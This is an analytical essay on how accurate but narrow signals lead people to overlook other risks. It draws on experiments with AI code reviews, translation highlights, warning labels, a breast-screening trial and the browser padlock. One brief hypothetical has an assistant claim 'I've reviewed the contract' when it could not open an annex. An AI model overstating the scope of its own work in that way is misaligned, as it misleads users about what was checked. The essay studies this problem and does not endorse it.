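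AI might also help indirectly by leaving the reader more time for other findings, but none of these experiments clearly shows this. In the tank experiment, the display went dark as soon as participants reported the tank, so they couldn't use the time the arrow had saved them. The radiologists in Gommers and colleagues' study spent about as long on each mammogram with AI as without it, but spent more of that time on the cancers. Warden's participants had help with the routine object and were, if anything, slightly worse at finding the bomb.

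Software with a wider scope would reduce the problem more directly. If one system reports nodules, broken ribs and enlarged hearts, the reader has fewer other findings to overlook. But the findings it doesn't cover would probably be rarer, and Kunar and colleagues' results suggest that people are bad at finding rare things. Readers might also find it harder to remember what a system with dozens of functions doesn't cover than to remember that a nodule detector covers only nodules.

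### Why the direct test is difficult

Researchers could add a broken rib to films on which the AI's report about nodules is correct, then compare radiologists who see the report with radiologists who don't. The main obstacle is the number of radiologists required. Suppose 30 percent miss the broken rib without the report and 40 percent miss it with the report. If each radiologist saw only one such film, the study would need roughly 360 in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference.

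The gorilla study had 24 radiologists, and Gommers and colleagues had 12. Researchers can use fewer people if each one reads many films with planted abnormalities, but readers who have seen two or three broken ribs will start looking for the next one. Yeh and colleagues got about 640 trials with a nuclear device from only 16 people. They could do that because they had told everyone in advance to watch for the device, whereas a radiologist using an AI system gets no such warning about a broken rib.

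## Experiments with language models, coding assistants and warning labels

A limited search found no experiment that directly tests the café owner's mistake with an AI assistant. Such an experiment would compare how often people notice a risk after the assistant correctly answers a question about something else with how often they notice it without that answer.

The evidence here is also thinner for AI than for older automation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites research on aviation and monitoring tasks in which people overlooked problems that a system failed to flag, but those systems did not use AI.

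None of the closest studies has every feature needed to answer the question. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) came closest in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*. They gave programmers an AI-written list of faults in a program and counted how many planted faults the programmers reported. Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025), in *QE4PE*, ran a similar study with translators, using highlights instead of a list. Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *From Preventive to Reactive*, observed programmers accepting AI-written code that left security problems unaddressed. Pennycook and colleagues studied warning labels on news headlines. Their work involved no AI assistant, but its logic matches the question well.

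| Experiment, closest first | Was the missed risk outside the signal's scope? | Was there a comparison without the signal? | What did the researchers measure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI code reviews (Tufano and colleagues) | No | Yes | Faults found |
| Highlights in translations (Sarti and colleagues) | No | Yes | Errors corrected |
| Warning labels (Pennycook and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | Belief in headlines |
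| Security of AI-written code (Bappy and colleagues) | Yes | No | Security problems noticed |

### Code reviews that start from an AI's list

Tufano and colleagues recruited 29 people with professional programming experience to review small programs, such as a stopwatch and a to-do list. The researchers had planted 48 faults across 12 versions of these programs. They asked each person to review one program from scratch, one starting from a review by GPT-4 (OpenAI's leading model in 2023), and one starting from a review that listed every planted fault. The analysis covered 24 reviews of each kind.

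GPT-4's reviews identified 42 percent of the planted faults on average. When people started from those reviews, they reported a median of 50 percent, the same as when they started without one. Tufano and colleagues conclude that the AI review biased people's behavior, so that they found hardly any planted faults it had not listed.

That conclusion depends on which faults GPT-4 found. It missed 58 percent of the planted faults. If reviewers kept every planted fault on its list, they added 8 percentage points, or about 14 percent of the faults it had missed. Whether that is low depends on how many of those faults people would have found alone, which the overall figures don't show. The table shows, under three assumptions, what unaided reviewers must have found to reach 50 percent overall.

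| Share of GPT-4's faults found by unaided reviewers | Share of the other faults they must have found |
|---|---|
| 50% | 50% |
| 80% | 28% |
| 100% | 14% |

In the top row, the AI review made people miss most of the unlisted faults that they would otherwise have found. In the bottom row it did no harm, because GPT-4 had found only the easy faults. The calculation is rough because it mixes an average with a median. The paper's regression is also imprecise. It estimates that the odds of reporting a planted fault were almost exactly the same with GPT-4's review as without it, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about half those odds to about double.

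A medical study gives separate results for the cases that the AI missed, a breakdown that is missing here. According to Sánchez, ten breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI missed, their median sensitivity was 71 percent without the prompts and 39 percent with them. This is good reason to take the top rows of the table seriously, although the AI made errors on an unusually large share of the cases.

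Starting from GPT-4's list also led different programmers to comment on the same places in the code. Across all their reviews, they commented on 371 different lines, compared with 484 across the reviews written from scratch. The average review covered about as many lines either way, so the list didn't clearly make each person's review narrower. The overlap matters for a team that relies on a second reviewer to catch what the first one missed.

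Reassurance probably doesn't explain any of these results. Reviewers with the AI list weren't significantly faster and were no more confident in their reviews. A list of faults also offers little reassurance. It may work more like a first finding on an X-ray, which can make a radiologist less likely to notice a second one.

The faults that GPT-4 missed were also within the scope of its review, because the researchers had asked it to review the whole program in detail. In one program, it missed code that converted numbers to hexadecimal using base 8 instead of base 16. A direct test would plant a fault in a program's logic and use a correct review that covered only something else, such as the documentation.

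In *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), an eye-tracking study of code review, some participants saw a piece of code labelled with the name of a fictional AI tool, and others saw the same code without a label. Researchers could repeat this comparison with a label that reads "documentation checked" to test whether it makes people examine the code's logic less closely.

### Highlights on some of the doubtful passages

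A tool that highlights doubtful passages warns readers about those passages, but it may also reassure them about the rest. *SpanUQ* (2026), which presents a method for estimating a language model's uncertainty about individual phrases, warns that readers may assume unhighlighted text has been checked. The danger is greatest for errors that a model repeats consistently, because methods that look for inconsistency give those errors low uncertainty and leave them unmarked.

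Sarti and colleagues tested error highlights with 24 professional translators, who corrected machine translations from English into Italian or Dutch. Three translators in each language worked without highlights. The others saw highlights based on a trained error detector, the translation model's own uncertainty, or the combined edits of other translators. The researchers had planted 13 serious errors, such as a deleted "not" or two swapped numbers. Translators corrected 44 percent of these without highlights and 60 to 63 percent with them.

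The trained detector marked six of the planted errors in both languages and three in neither, which allows a comparison of marked and unmarked errors. These are averages of the correction rates that Sarti and colleagues list for each error:

| | Corrected without highlights | Corrected with the detector's highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Six errors marked in both languages | 61% | 78% |
| Three errors marked in neither | 39% | 36% |

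Even translators without highlights corrected the three unmarked errors less often than the marked ones, so most of the gap in the right-hand column reflects how hard the errors were to spot, not neglect caused by the highlights. With highlights, the average correction rate for unmarked errors fell only slightly, from 39 to 36 percent.

It also hides large changes in both directions. All six translators without highlights corrected a piece of added text, compared with half of those who had the detector's highlights elsewhere. The correction rates for two wrong acronyms rose, one from 0 to 25 percent and the other from 17 to 33 percent. For the Italian translators, the detector had marked another wrong acronym in the same passage as one of these, which may have drawn attention to both. With six translators per condition, even the fall from all to half could be due to chance.

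Editing rates give a fuller picture, because they cover all the text and not just 13 errors. This table shows how much of the text that the detector left unmarked the translators changed:

| | Without highlights | With the detector's highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Italian, medical abstracts | 2% | 11% |
| Italian, social media posts | 6% | 18% |
| Dutch, medical abstracts | 9% | 6% |
| Dutch, social media posts | 17% | 8% |

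The Dutch translators behaved as if the highlights had diverted their attention from unmarked text. On social media posts, they changed marked text nearly as often as colleagues who saw the same text without highlights (30 versus 36 percent), but changed unmarked text only half as often. The Italian translators with highlights edited both marked and unmarked text more than those without. Each cell of the table reflects only three people, and translators varied greatly in how much they edited.

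Fewer edits don't necessarily mean more errors, since many edits are a matter of taste. In the sample that other translators later checked, Dutch translators who saw the detector's highlights left 134 errors on average, compared with 101 for those without highlights. But Dutch translators who saw highlights based on the model's uncertainty also edited less of the unmarked text, and they left only 84 errors.

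Some translators said the highlights missed errors, so they ignored the highlights and checked every sentence. The students who knew that their gauge alarm missed faults did much the same.

### Highlights on a chatbot's answers

Kamei, Sakata and colleagues (2026), in *The Performance-Perception Gap in Hallucination-Risk Visualization*, studied highlights on answers that an AI system had written from a set of documents. Twelve people read answers about a fictional company, some with planted errors, and took short quizzes on the facts. They could check the original documents. They got 78 percent of the questions right without highlights and 84 to 88 percent with them.

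This shows that highlights help, but not whether they make people miss errors in the unmarked text. The detector flagged all 104 sentences that the researchers had labeled as errors, along with 19 correct ones, so the unmarked text contained no planted errors.

In a follow-up that came closer to testing this, the same 12 people read 20 more answers, and the researchers deliberately reversed the detector's judgments on half of them. Quiz scores were 79 percent on the altered half and 90 percent on the rest. Kamei and colleagues didn't separate errors that had lost their highlights from correct sentences that had gained one, so either could explain the drop. People had scored about the same with no highlights, though on different questions, so the bad highlights may have removed the benefit without making people do worse than they would have unaided.

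In a larger experiment on checking AI answers, *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions with AI answers, half of which were wrong. Some people saw a single uncertainty score for the whole answer, some saw a score for each step of the reasoning, some saw shading on individual words, and some saw no uncertainty information.

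People who saw shaded words agreed with the AI more often than people who saw no uncertainty information (73 versus 67 percent), but their own answers were no more accurate. People who saw scores for each step clicked on source links less often, in about 32 percent of cases compared with 56 percent, and ran fewer web searches. Another analysis in the paper gives lower click rates for this group, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

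This result is troubling because the display was meant to show people where the answer was weak. Some participants seem to have relied on it instead of checking, and one said that the AI tool already summarized all the key information. But participants judged each answer as a whole, so we can't tell from this experiment whether they neglected the unmarked parts in particular.

People may also prefer displays that help them no more than the alternatives. Participants in Kamei and colleagues' study ranked highlights with written explanations as the most useful, although the explanations didn't measurably improve accuracy. They also opened the documents less often with explanations, about 9 times per 20 answers compared with 12, but the evidence for this difference was weak. Pedestrians in the two-lane crossing experiment preferred "Walk", the message that misled more of them.

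### Missing warning labels as reassurance

Pennycook and colleagues found that putting warnings on some false headlines can make people more willing to believe headlines that have no warning. They called this the implied truth effect. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), a study of labels on AI-generated images, attributes it to readers assuming that unlabeled content has passed a fact check. *A Comparative Evaluation of Interventions Against Misinformation* (2022) describes the effect the same way.

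This closely parallels the café contract. Each warning is correct about its own headline and gives no direct information about any other. People can see the other headlines, so a blocked view can't explain the mistake. They probably overestimate how much the fact-checkers have covered, just as the café owner might think that the assistant "checked the contract".

Some increase in belief in unlabeled headlines is reasonable, though. Suppose that half of 100 headlines are false and fact-checkers put warnings on 20 of those 50. Of the 80 headlines left unlabeled, 50 are true. A reader who knows these numbers should raise the probability that an unlabeled headline is true from 50 to 62.5 percent. A reader who assumes that the fact-checkers caught every false headline would raise it to 100 percent. If the fact-checkers had labeled only 2 headlines, the correct probability would be about 51 percent.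 An experiment can therefore show that people read too much into missing labels only if it accounts for the share of false headlines that carried warnings and what participants knew about that share.

The parallel is limited in two ways. An unlabeled headline may be false in the same way as a labeled one, but an indemnity clause is a different kind of problem from late payment. Also, someone who wrongly believes a headline has noticed it, while the owner doesn't notice clause 11 and so never judges it.

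Warnings can also make people more suspicious in general. According to *A Comparative Evaluation of Interventions Against Misinformation*, a general warning about misleading information makes both false and true headlines seem less accurate. This is consistent with the implied truth effect, because a general warning doesn't single out any headline, so readers have no reason to think that the rest have passed a check. The wording and placement of a warning can therefore determine whether it makes other content seem more or less accurate.

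People must also notice which items carry a label before they can draw conclusions from its absence. In *Does the Source of a Warning Matter?* (2024), about 90 percent of people who had seen warnings remembered seeing them, but on average they correctly recalled only 60 percent of the headlines that had carried one. Someone who forgets which headlines were labeled could trust a labeled one too.

### Security faults in working code

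Trying out AI-written code can give a programmer a narrow signal. A programmer might ask for a web page where users can edit their profiles, try it and see that it works. The program may still let anyone edit anyone else's profile. The successful trial correctly shows that the editing feature works, but it doesn't test whether the page is secure.

Working code is poor evidence of security. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on AI-written code, reports that attacks succeeded against about half of the programs that worked correctly in the BaxBench benchmark. In another benchmark, SusVibes, most of the working solutions from coding agents were insecure, even when the request included hints about the vulnerability. The rates depend on the models tested.

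In the best-known experiment with programmers, from 2023, Perry and colleagues gave some participants an AI assistant and others none. According to *Beyond Passing Tests*, those with the assistant wrote significantly less secure code and were more likely to believe that their code was secure.

The experiment had a comparison group, but it doesn't separate the assistant's effect on attention from its effect on the initial code. Suppose that 60 of 100 programs written with AI start out with a security fault, compared with 40 of 100 written without it, and that programmers in both groups notice and fix half of the faults. The AI group ends up with 30 insecure programs and the other group with 20, although both were equally vigilant. To measure vigilance, researchers would have to give both groups the same faulty code. The difference in belief is more informative, since people with the assistant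 were more likely to think their code was secure even though they had less reason to.

Bappy and colleagues studied a more recent assistant, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They interviewed 15 professional developers between November 2025 and January 2026 and then watched 14 of them work with it. Participants could add a feature, start a project or fix a bug. The instructions didn't mention security, but each task involved it.

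Only two of the 14 developers caught security problems that the task hadn't mentioned. One saw that the AI's code for updating a profile took the user's identity from the request, so anyone could pose as another user. The other asked the assistant whether any security concerns remained, and it described a type of attack the developer hadn't thought of. The remaining 12 either didn't review the code for security or were satisfied with code that still had vulnerabilities.

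The developers had just discussed security with the researchers, so the subject should have been fresh in their minds. Yet the paper's main account of the sessions says that none of them mentioned it in their first request to the assistant, though another passage says 12 of the 14 didn't. Several had said in the interview that they treated AI as a junior colleague whose work needed checking. Lack of knowledge therefore doesn't fully explain the misses, and knowing that AI code can be insecure wasn't enough to make the developers check for problems.

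But nobody did the same tasks without AI, and developers overlooked security long before they had assistants. The 86 percent who missed the problems is almost the same as the share of radiologists who missed the gorilla with no machine involved. With 14 people, the true share who would miss such problems could be from about 57 to 98 percent. The study setting may also have lowered people's standards. One developer was satisfied with the result but said he wouldn't be "in actual job life".

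In an experiment, Serafini and colleagues controlled what ChatGPT suggested to developers. According to Bappy and colleagues' summary, the developers often accepted insecure suggestions, including MD5, an outdated method for scrambling data such as passwords. Like the radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' study, these developers followed wrong advice, so the experiment provides little evidence about risks that correct advice doesn't cover.

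### Confident wording

An assistant can give the same answer in a firm or a hesitant tone. In an October 2026 review of clinical reasoning, Sánchez considers it plausible that fluent, confident language makes people rely too much on AI, but notes that none of the reviewed studies tested this directly.

Researchers have tested parts of the idea outside clinical practice. Villavicencio and colleagues describe an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which the phrase "I'm not sure, but..." made people rely less on an AI system when it was wrong. An impersonal version, "there is an uncertainty, but...", worked less well. Villavicencio and colleagues also cite Metzger and colleagues, who found that written disclaimers about a model's limits can reduce excessive trust. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that people relied less on wrong answers when the explanations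 contained inconsistencies.

So wording affects how much people rely on wrong answers, which gives Sánchez's concern more support than it has from the clinical studies alone. But hedging isn't the only factor. In Villavicencio and colleagues' experiment, a single uncertainty score made people less confident in their own answers without significantly changing how often they agreed with the AI. Sánchez also cites a study in which the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy about as much whether it was attributed to an AI system or a human expert.

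Formatting can make an answer more convincing, too. In *HoT* (2025), 63 students judged whether AI answers to math and reading questions were correct. Some saw ordinary step-by-step answers, while others saw versions that highlighted the facts supporting each answer. The highlights cut the average time per answer from 62 to 47 seconds. Students who saw them accepted more of the correct answers (84 percent, versus 79 percent without highlights) but caught fewer of the wrong ones (55 percent versus 72 percent). At those rates, highlights improve overall accuracy only if the AI is right more than about three-quarters of the time.

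These experiments measured whether people accepted the answer in front of them, not whether a confident answer made them miss something else. It isn't obvious how a hedge would affect what they miss. If the assistant tells the café owner "I think it's thirty days, but check clause 6", she has a reason to open the contract, and she may notice the indemnity in clause 11. She may also go straight to clause 6, find that the assistant was right and close the file, because the hedge gave her reason to doubt only the answer about payment. Researchers could test this by giving people the same correct answer with and without the hedge and counting how many find the indemnity.

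### What assistants leave out themselves

The café owner's assistant did what she asked. But a narrow signal would become misleading if an assistant left out something its user would expect to be told. If the contract had an annex that the assistant couldn't open, "I've reviewed the contract" would imply that it had read the annex too. The owner couldn't tell that it hadn't, however carefully she thought about what she had asked.

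AI reviewers can also overlook what is missing from a document. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI systems. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. Together they caught 93, and Litvak had created the other seven by deleting information. For the café owner, this suggests that several assistants together might find a harmful clause but overlook a missing one, such as a limit on how much she could owe.

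A long list of comments can make a review look more complete than it is. *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) compared ChatGPT-4's suggestions with 739 comments from human reviewers on 240 proposed code changes. ChatGPT recommended about 2.4 times as many changes as the humans, but identified only 10 percent of the problems the humans had raised. Litvak's results show that newer systems can do much better, though the task was to find errors planted in papers rather than problems in code.

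A user might ask a second assistant to look for what the first one missed, but this would help less if AI reviewers were also easily distracted. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) examined whether a blatant error in a scientific paper draws an AI reviewer's attention away from a subtler one. Reviewers detected errors 4.9 percentage points less often when the worst of the other errors was blatant than when it was clear, but the 95 percent interval ran from 11.8 points lower to 1.2 points higher. Every copy of a paper contained four errors, so the comparison couldn't show whether reviewers would have caught an error more often if it had been the only one.

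## Trials and records of systems in routine use

Experiments with a few dozen people can show that a machine's output changes what people notice, but not how often this causes harm in ordinary work. The largest test in ordinary work is a Swedish breast-screening trial in which one radiologist, instead of two, read the mammogram when an AI system gave it a reassuring score.

### Breast screening with fewer human readings

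The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial, or MASAI, randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported or standard screening between April 2021 and December 2022. In standard screening, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the AI group, software first gave each mammogram a cancer risk score from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of mammograms at each level. Two radiologists then read each mammogram that scored 10, and one radiologist read each of the others.

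Lång, Josefsson and colleagues report in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* that the radiologists could see the software's score for every mammogram. The software also marked suspicious areas if the score was 8 or higher, but radiologists first read the image without the marks. So for about seven in ten mammograms, the only reader saw a low score and no marks.

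If low scores made radiologists careless, the AI group should have had more interval cancers. These are breast cancers that screening didn't detect and that doctors diagnose before the next screening round or within two years of the last one. The table combines results from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) with the final results from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026).

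| | AI-supported screening | Standard screening |
|---|---|---|
| Women analyzed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

The interval cancer rate was 12 percent lower with AI, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 35 percent lower to 18 percent higher. The researchers had decided in advance to accept a rate up to 20 percent higher, so the AI group narrowly passed. This is good evidence that cutting human readings by 44 percent didn't cause a large rise in missed breast cancers, but it doesn't establish that AI reduced them.

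Some relaxation about low scores was also justified. Lång and colleagues report that, in earlier studies, 87 to 90 percent of the cancers found at screening and 45 percent of interval cancers received a score of 10 from the same version of the software. If those shares applied to the standard group, about 80 of its 355 cancers would have scored below 10, or roughly 1 cancer per 600 women with such a score, compared with 1 per 150 in the whole group.

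Better software may not make low scores much safer. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compares an older and a newer version of one system. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5 percent of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1 percent with the older one, but both gave it to only about 45 percent of interval cancers. A second reader wouldn't have caught all the others, because only 20 to 30 percent of interval cancers show highly suspicious signs on the previous mammogram, according to Lång and colleagues.

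MASAI's overall result does not rule out some harm from reassurance, because the AI group differed from the standard group in several ways. Its radiologists saw risk scores and marks, and were told to call back women in the top 1 percent of risk unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. Suppose low scores made single readers miss 10 cancers that two readers without AI would have found. If the marks and high scores helped them find 86 others, the AI group would still have found 76 more cancers than the standard group, which was the actual difference. Researchers could isolate the effect of reassurance by keeping the single reading but hiding the low scores from half of the readers.

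Sánchez points out that none of the trial's analyses measured overdiagnosis (finding cancers that would never have caused harm) or deaths from breast cancer. Overdiagnosis would raise the number of cancers found at screening without preventing any interval cancers, so the interval cancer rate is the more reliable measure of what readers missed.

Reliance may also grow with years of use. Sánchez describes a before-and-after study of colonoscopies done without AI. Doctors' detection rate for adenomas (growths that can become cancer) fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent after they had used AI routinely. Something else may have changed over the same period, so the study is weak evidence that AI caused the fall.

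### The lymphomas that MASAI left out

All of these results concern breast cancer, the disease the software looks for, so they can't show whether a low score makes radiologists miss other conditions.

One such condition in the trial was lymphoma, a cancer of the lymphatic system. Radiologists called back five women because of enlarged lymph nodes that turned out to be lymphoma. Hernström and colleagues left these women out of the analysis, four from the AI group and one from the standard group. Lång and colleagues explain that radiologists had not called them back on suspicion of breast cancer.

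Five cases are far too few to compare the groups, since a split of four to one could easily be chance. The cases do show that radiologists in the AI group could still notice a condition that the trial wasn't counting. To learn whether low scores made them notice less, researchers would need to know how many lymphomas were visible on mammograms but went unreported. They could reexamine the mammograms of women in both groups who were later diagnosed with lymphoma, although even 100,000 women might yield too few cases.

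### Twice as many code changes

AI systems also review computer code, usually with less follow-up than in a cancer trial. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer had told engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. The data covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests (proposed changes to a program) from January 2024 to April 2026. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

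The share of changes reviewed by a person other than the author fell from 89 to 68 percent, while the share reviewed by an AI tool rose from about 19 to 84 percent. People commented on 39 percent of changes at the start and 21 percent at the end. Yet the share of changes that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, declined slightly.

That is mildly reassuring, since a lot of obviously broken code should have led to more reverts. But developers revert a change only after someone has noticed a fault, traced it to that change and decided to undo the change instead of patching it, so reverts don't reveal security holes that nobody has found.

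The share of changes that developers revert can stay the same while unnoticed faults increase, as an invented example shows. Suppose that 40 of 1,000 changes contain faults, and developers notice and revert 20 of them. After AI doubles the output, 120 of 2,000 changes contain faults, and developers notice and revert 40. Reverts stay at 2 percent of changes, but unnoticed faults rise from 20 to 80.

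He and colleagues acknowledge that counting reverts misses defects and incidents, and they claim only that they found no sudden drop in quality. They also checked whether developers opened more bug fixes than new features in the week or two after merging AI-written code, and found no significant difference. That check also depends on someone noticing the bug. Output rose steeply in early 2026, so many of the changes were only a few months old when the data ended.

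Lack of time explains the fall in human review at least as well as reviewers relaxing because an AI tool had checked the code. The number of changes roughly tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half. The typical reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout and dealt with the extra work by approving more changes without comment. Late in the study, the company also began to let some changes through with only AI review and automatic approval, so those changes had no human reviewer who could have been reassured.

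Outside this company, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organizations working on AI. Human review was typically 8.1 percentage points less common for changes with traces of AI use than for others. The gap disappeared when the analysis was weighted by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific people accounted for much of it. Neither study compares how carefully the same reviewers read code with and without an AI tool's approval, so neither can show that the approval makes them less careful.

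### The browser padlock

The padlock in a web browser's address bar is an older reassuring signal, and a clear example of one that was accurate but narrow in scope. It meant that the connection to the website used HTTPS, which encrypts data so that outsiders cannot read or alter it between the browser and the site. It gave no assurance about the site's owner, so a criminal could run a fake bank website with a properly encrypted connection.

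Google's Chrome team announced the removal of the padlock icon, which browsers had shown since the 1990s, in *An Update on the Lock Icon* (Chromium Blog, 2023). In 2013, only 14 percent of the million most popular sites supported HTTPS. By 2023, more than 95 percent of pages loaded in Chrome on Windows used it, and so did nearly all phishing sites, which imitate real ones to steal passwords and other details. If honest and dishonest sites are equally likely to show a padlock, Bayes' rule implies that seeing one shouldn't change anyone's estimate of a site's honesty.

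Many people thought the browser padlock meant more than a secure connection. In *It builds trust with the customers*, von Zezschwitz, Chen and Stark, who worked at Google, surveyed 1,880 Chrome users in the United States. When asked to choose what the padlock meant from a list, 11 percent selected only that the connection was secure. 59 percent selected that and other meanings, such as that it was safe to enter data, and 30 percent selected only other meanings. The 11 percent figure may understate how many people understood the padlock, because one of the options counted as wrong was "the website is secure", which some people might use loosely to mean the connection.

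Each person in the survey also saw a picture of an unfamiliar online shop with the padlock, a neutral settings icon or no icon. With the padlock, 74 percent said they would probably continue with their order, compared with 53 percent with the settings icon and 50 percent with no icon. Part of that gap probably arose because people were used to seeing a padlock and were alarmed when it was missing. Among those who didn't mention the padlock or its absence, 63 percent of people shown the padlock and 61 percent of people shown no icon said they would probably continue.

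The best evidence that people read too much into the padlock comes from those who mentioned it when explaining their judgment of the shop. Of those who misunderstood its meaning, 88 percent considered the shop trustworthy, compared with 75 percent of those who understood it. More precise wording also reassured people, who became more willing to buy after seeing a panel stating that the connection was secure. Among those who had noticed that the padlock was missing and saw no icon in its place, the share willing to continue rose from 17 to 78 percent.

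The shop in the survey was legitimate, so there were no signs of fraud to miss. An experiment by Ma and colleagues comes closer to the café owner's mistake. According to a summary by von Zezschwitz and colleagues, more participants clicked on phishing links or entered passwords on phishing sites when browsers showed signs of HTTPS than when they didn't. Those signs were accurate, but HTTPS doesn't rule out fraud. The result supports the idea that a true signal can leave people more exposed to another risk, though the summary gives no figures and doesn't show whether participants overlooked clues or saw them and discounted them.

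Other people hardly use the padlock at all. In an earlier study by Schechter and colleagues, every participant entered a password during simulated online banking, even after the researchers had removed the padlock and the HTTPS prefix. People who ignore the padlock can't be misled by it, which limits the harm it could do across all users.

Google redesigned Chrome's padlock icon in 2016 because people misunderstood it. In 2023 it announced that it would replace the padlock with a settings icon, which it thought would look easier to click and would not imply that a site was trustworthy. Google also saw less reason to draw attention to encryption because it had become normal. Chrome would still warn people about unencrypted connections. The Chromium Blog reports that people in a trial of the new icon opened the site controls more often, but gives no figures on whether fewer of them fell for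 phishing.

### Why incident records may miss the effect

MASAI could count missed cancers because the researchers followed every woman, whether or not anyone suspected a mistake. Incident records usually begin when someone suspects a mistake, and what people suspect depends on what the AI system did.

| What happened | What a complete log would contain | How the case would probably look |
|---|---|---|
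| The AI gives wrong advice and a person follows it | The wrong advice | An AI error that a person didn't catch |
| The AI misses something it should have found, and so does the person | A low score or "no findings" | A human error, unless someone checks the AI's result |
| The AI is right about one risk and the person misses another | A correct answer | A human error unrelated to the AI |

Karraz and Shahin focus on the second row, which they call "AI omission trust". They argue that people attribute harm more readily to what a system did than to what it failed to do, so the clinician gets the blame when the system fails to act.

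Better logs would help investigators with those cases, but less with those in the third row. If the café owner's supplier sued her over clause 11, her lawyer could read the whole conversation with the assistant and find only a correct answer about clause 6, with no sign of a malfunction. Driverless-taxi records have a similar gap, since they may not mention a taxi that stopped for a pedestrian if another car injured that pedestrian.

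An investigator who suspected the assistant would still have to work out what the owner would have done without it, and her earlier reading habits could help. If she used to read every contract to the end and stopped after she began using the assistant, its answers would be a plausible cause. If she had never read past the payment terms, they probably made no difference. Her own explanation would be weaker evidence, because someone who has made an expensive mistake has a reason to blame the software.

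An incident report that lists an AI system's "all clear" as a factor therefore needs more evidence than the fact that the all-clear preceded the incident. At a minimum, investigators should establish what the system had checked, whether the person saw the result, and whether that person or colleagues normally made the missing check when there was no all-clear. Even a well-supported case wouldn't show how common such incidents are, because nobody files a report when an all-clear does no harm or gives someone time to find a different problem.

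Hospitals could learn more by auditing ordinary cases. A hospital that uses nodule software could take a random sample of chest X-rays from before and after it introduced the software, have specialists look for broken ribs, and compare their findings with the original reports. If the share of missed fractures rose only on X-rays the software had correctly cleared of nodules, reassurance would be a plausible cause. A rise on every kind of X-ray would more likely be due to a heavier workload or a change in staff.

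## Tests of measures that bring attention back to unflagged risks

Measures that make people safer can also help show why they missed the second threat. The measures with the best evidence come from road safety, and some work even if the pedestrian still believes every lane is safe.

### Stopping the first car farther back

In the minivan example, the van stopped just short of the crosswalk. This table uses the same speeds and widths, but the van stops farther back, at an advance yield line.

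| Where the van stops | When the pedestrian and second driver can first see each other | How far away the second car is | Time left before the collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just short of the crosswalk | 2.6 seconds after the pedestrian leaves the curb | 75 feet | 1.7 seconds |
| 30 feet back | 1.7 seconds | 115 feet | 2.6 seconds |
| 50 feet back | 1.1 seconds | 139 feet | 3.2 seconds |

With the van 30 feet back, a driver who takes one second to react has about 71 feet left to brake instead of 31. The pedestrian is still about six feet short of the second lane and can stop.

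Van Houten describes a field trial at 24 crosswalks on multilane streets in Halifax, Nova Scotia. Researchers randomly chose 12 to receive advance yield markings and a "Yield Here to Pedestrians" sign, 23 to 65 feet before the crosswalk. At these crosswalks, conflicts between vehicles and pedestrians fell from about 10–15 per 100 crossings to fewer than 5, while conflicts at the other 12 hardly changed. The share of drivers who yielded rose from around 70–75 percent to around 80–85 percent. The improvement was still there six months later, and the city had run no publicity campaign that could explain it.

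The sign may account for much of the reduction in conflicts. Van Houten and Malenfant (1999), in *Canadian Research on Pedestrian Safety*, summarize an earlier study at two crosswalks with flashing beacons. A "Stop Here for Pedestrians" sign 50 feet before the crosswalk reduced conflicts requiring evasive action by 67 percent. The sign and a painted line together reduced them by 90 percent, and this reduction lasted for at least a year. Huybers, Van Houten and Malenfant (2004), in *Reducing conflicts between motor vehicles and pedestrians*, also found that a sign alone reduced conflicts and made drivers yield farther back.

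These trials counted conflicts of every kind. Fisher and Garay-Vega point out that the earlier field data don't show whether any crossings involved a multiple threat, so the improvement might have come entirely from drivers who could already see the pedestrian.

### A clearer view or a reminder to drivers

Fisher and Garay-Vega used a driving simulator to test how drivers respond to hidden pedestrians. Half of their 36 drivers saw advance yield markings and signs 30 feet before each crosswalk, and the other half saw ordinary stop lines 10 feet before it. At crosswalks where a vehicle blocked part of the view but no pedestrian was present, 69 percent of drivers with the advance markings looked for one, compared with 47 percent of the others. When a pedestrian later stepped out from behind a stopped vehicle, 61 percent of the drivers with advance markings yielded, and none of the others did.

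The markings therefore seem to remind drivers to look, as well as giving them a better view. Another simulator experiment supports this. Fisher and colleagues gave 24 drivers a task that imitated a phone conversation and sent them past nine crosswalks. The group with ordinary stop lines had 16 crashes, and the group with advance markings had 2. At one crosswalk where nothing hid the pedestrian, the groups had 6 and 2 crashes, a difference that a clearer view can't explain.

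But drivers' view of the crosswalk also matters. The same researchers parked a minivan beside a crosswalk on a real street in Greenfield, Massachusetts, and had a colleague step off the curb as a car approached. More drivers stopped after the town added advance markings, and the share who stopped rose markedly when the researchers also left the nearest parking space empty.

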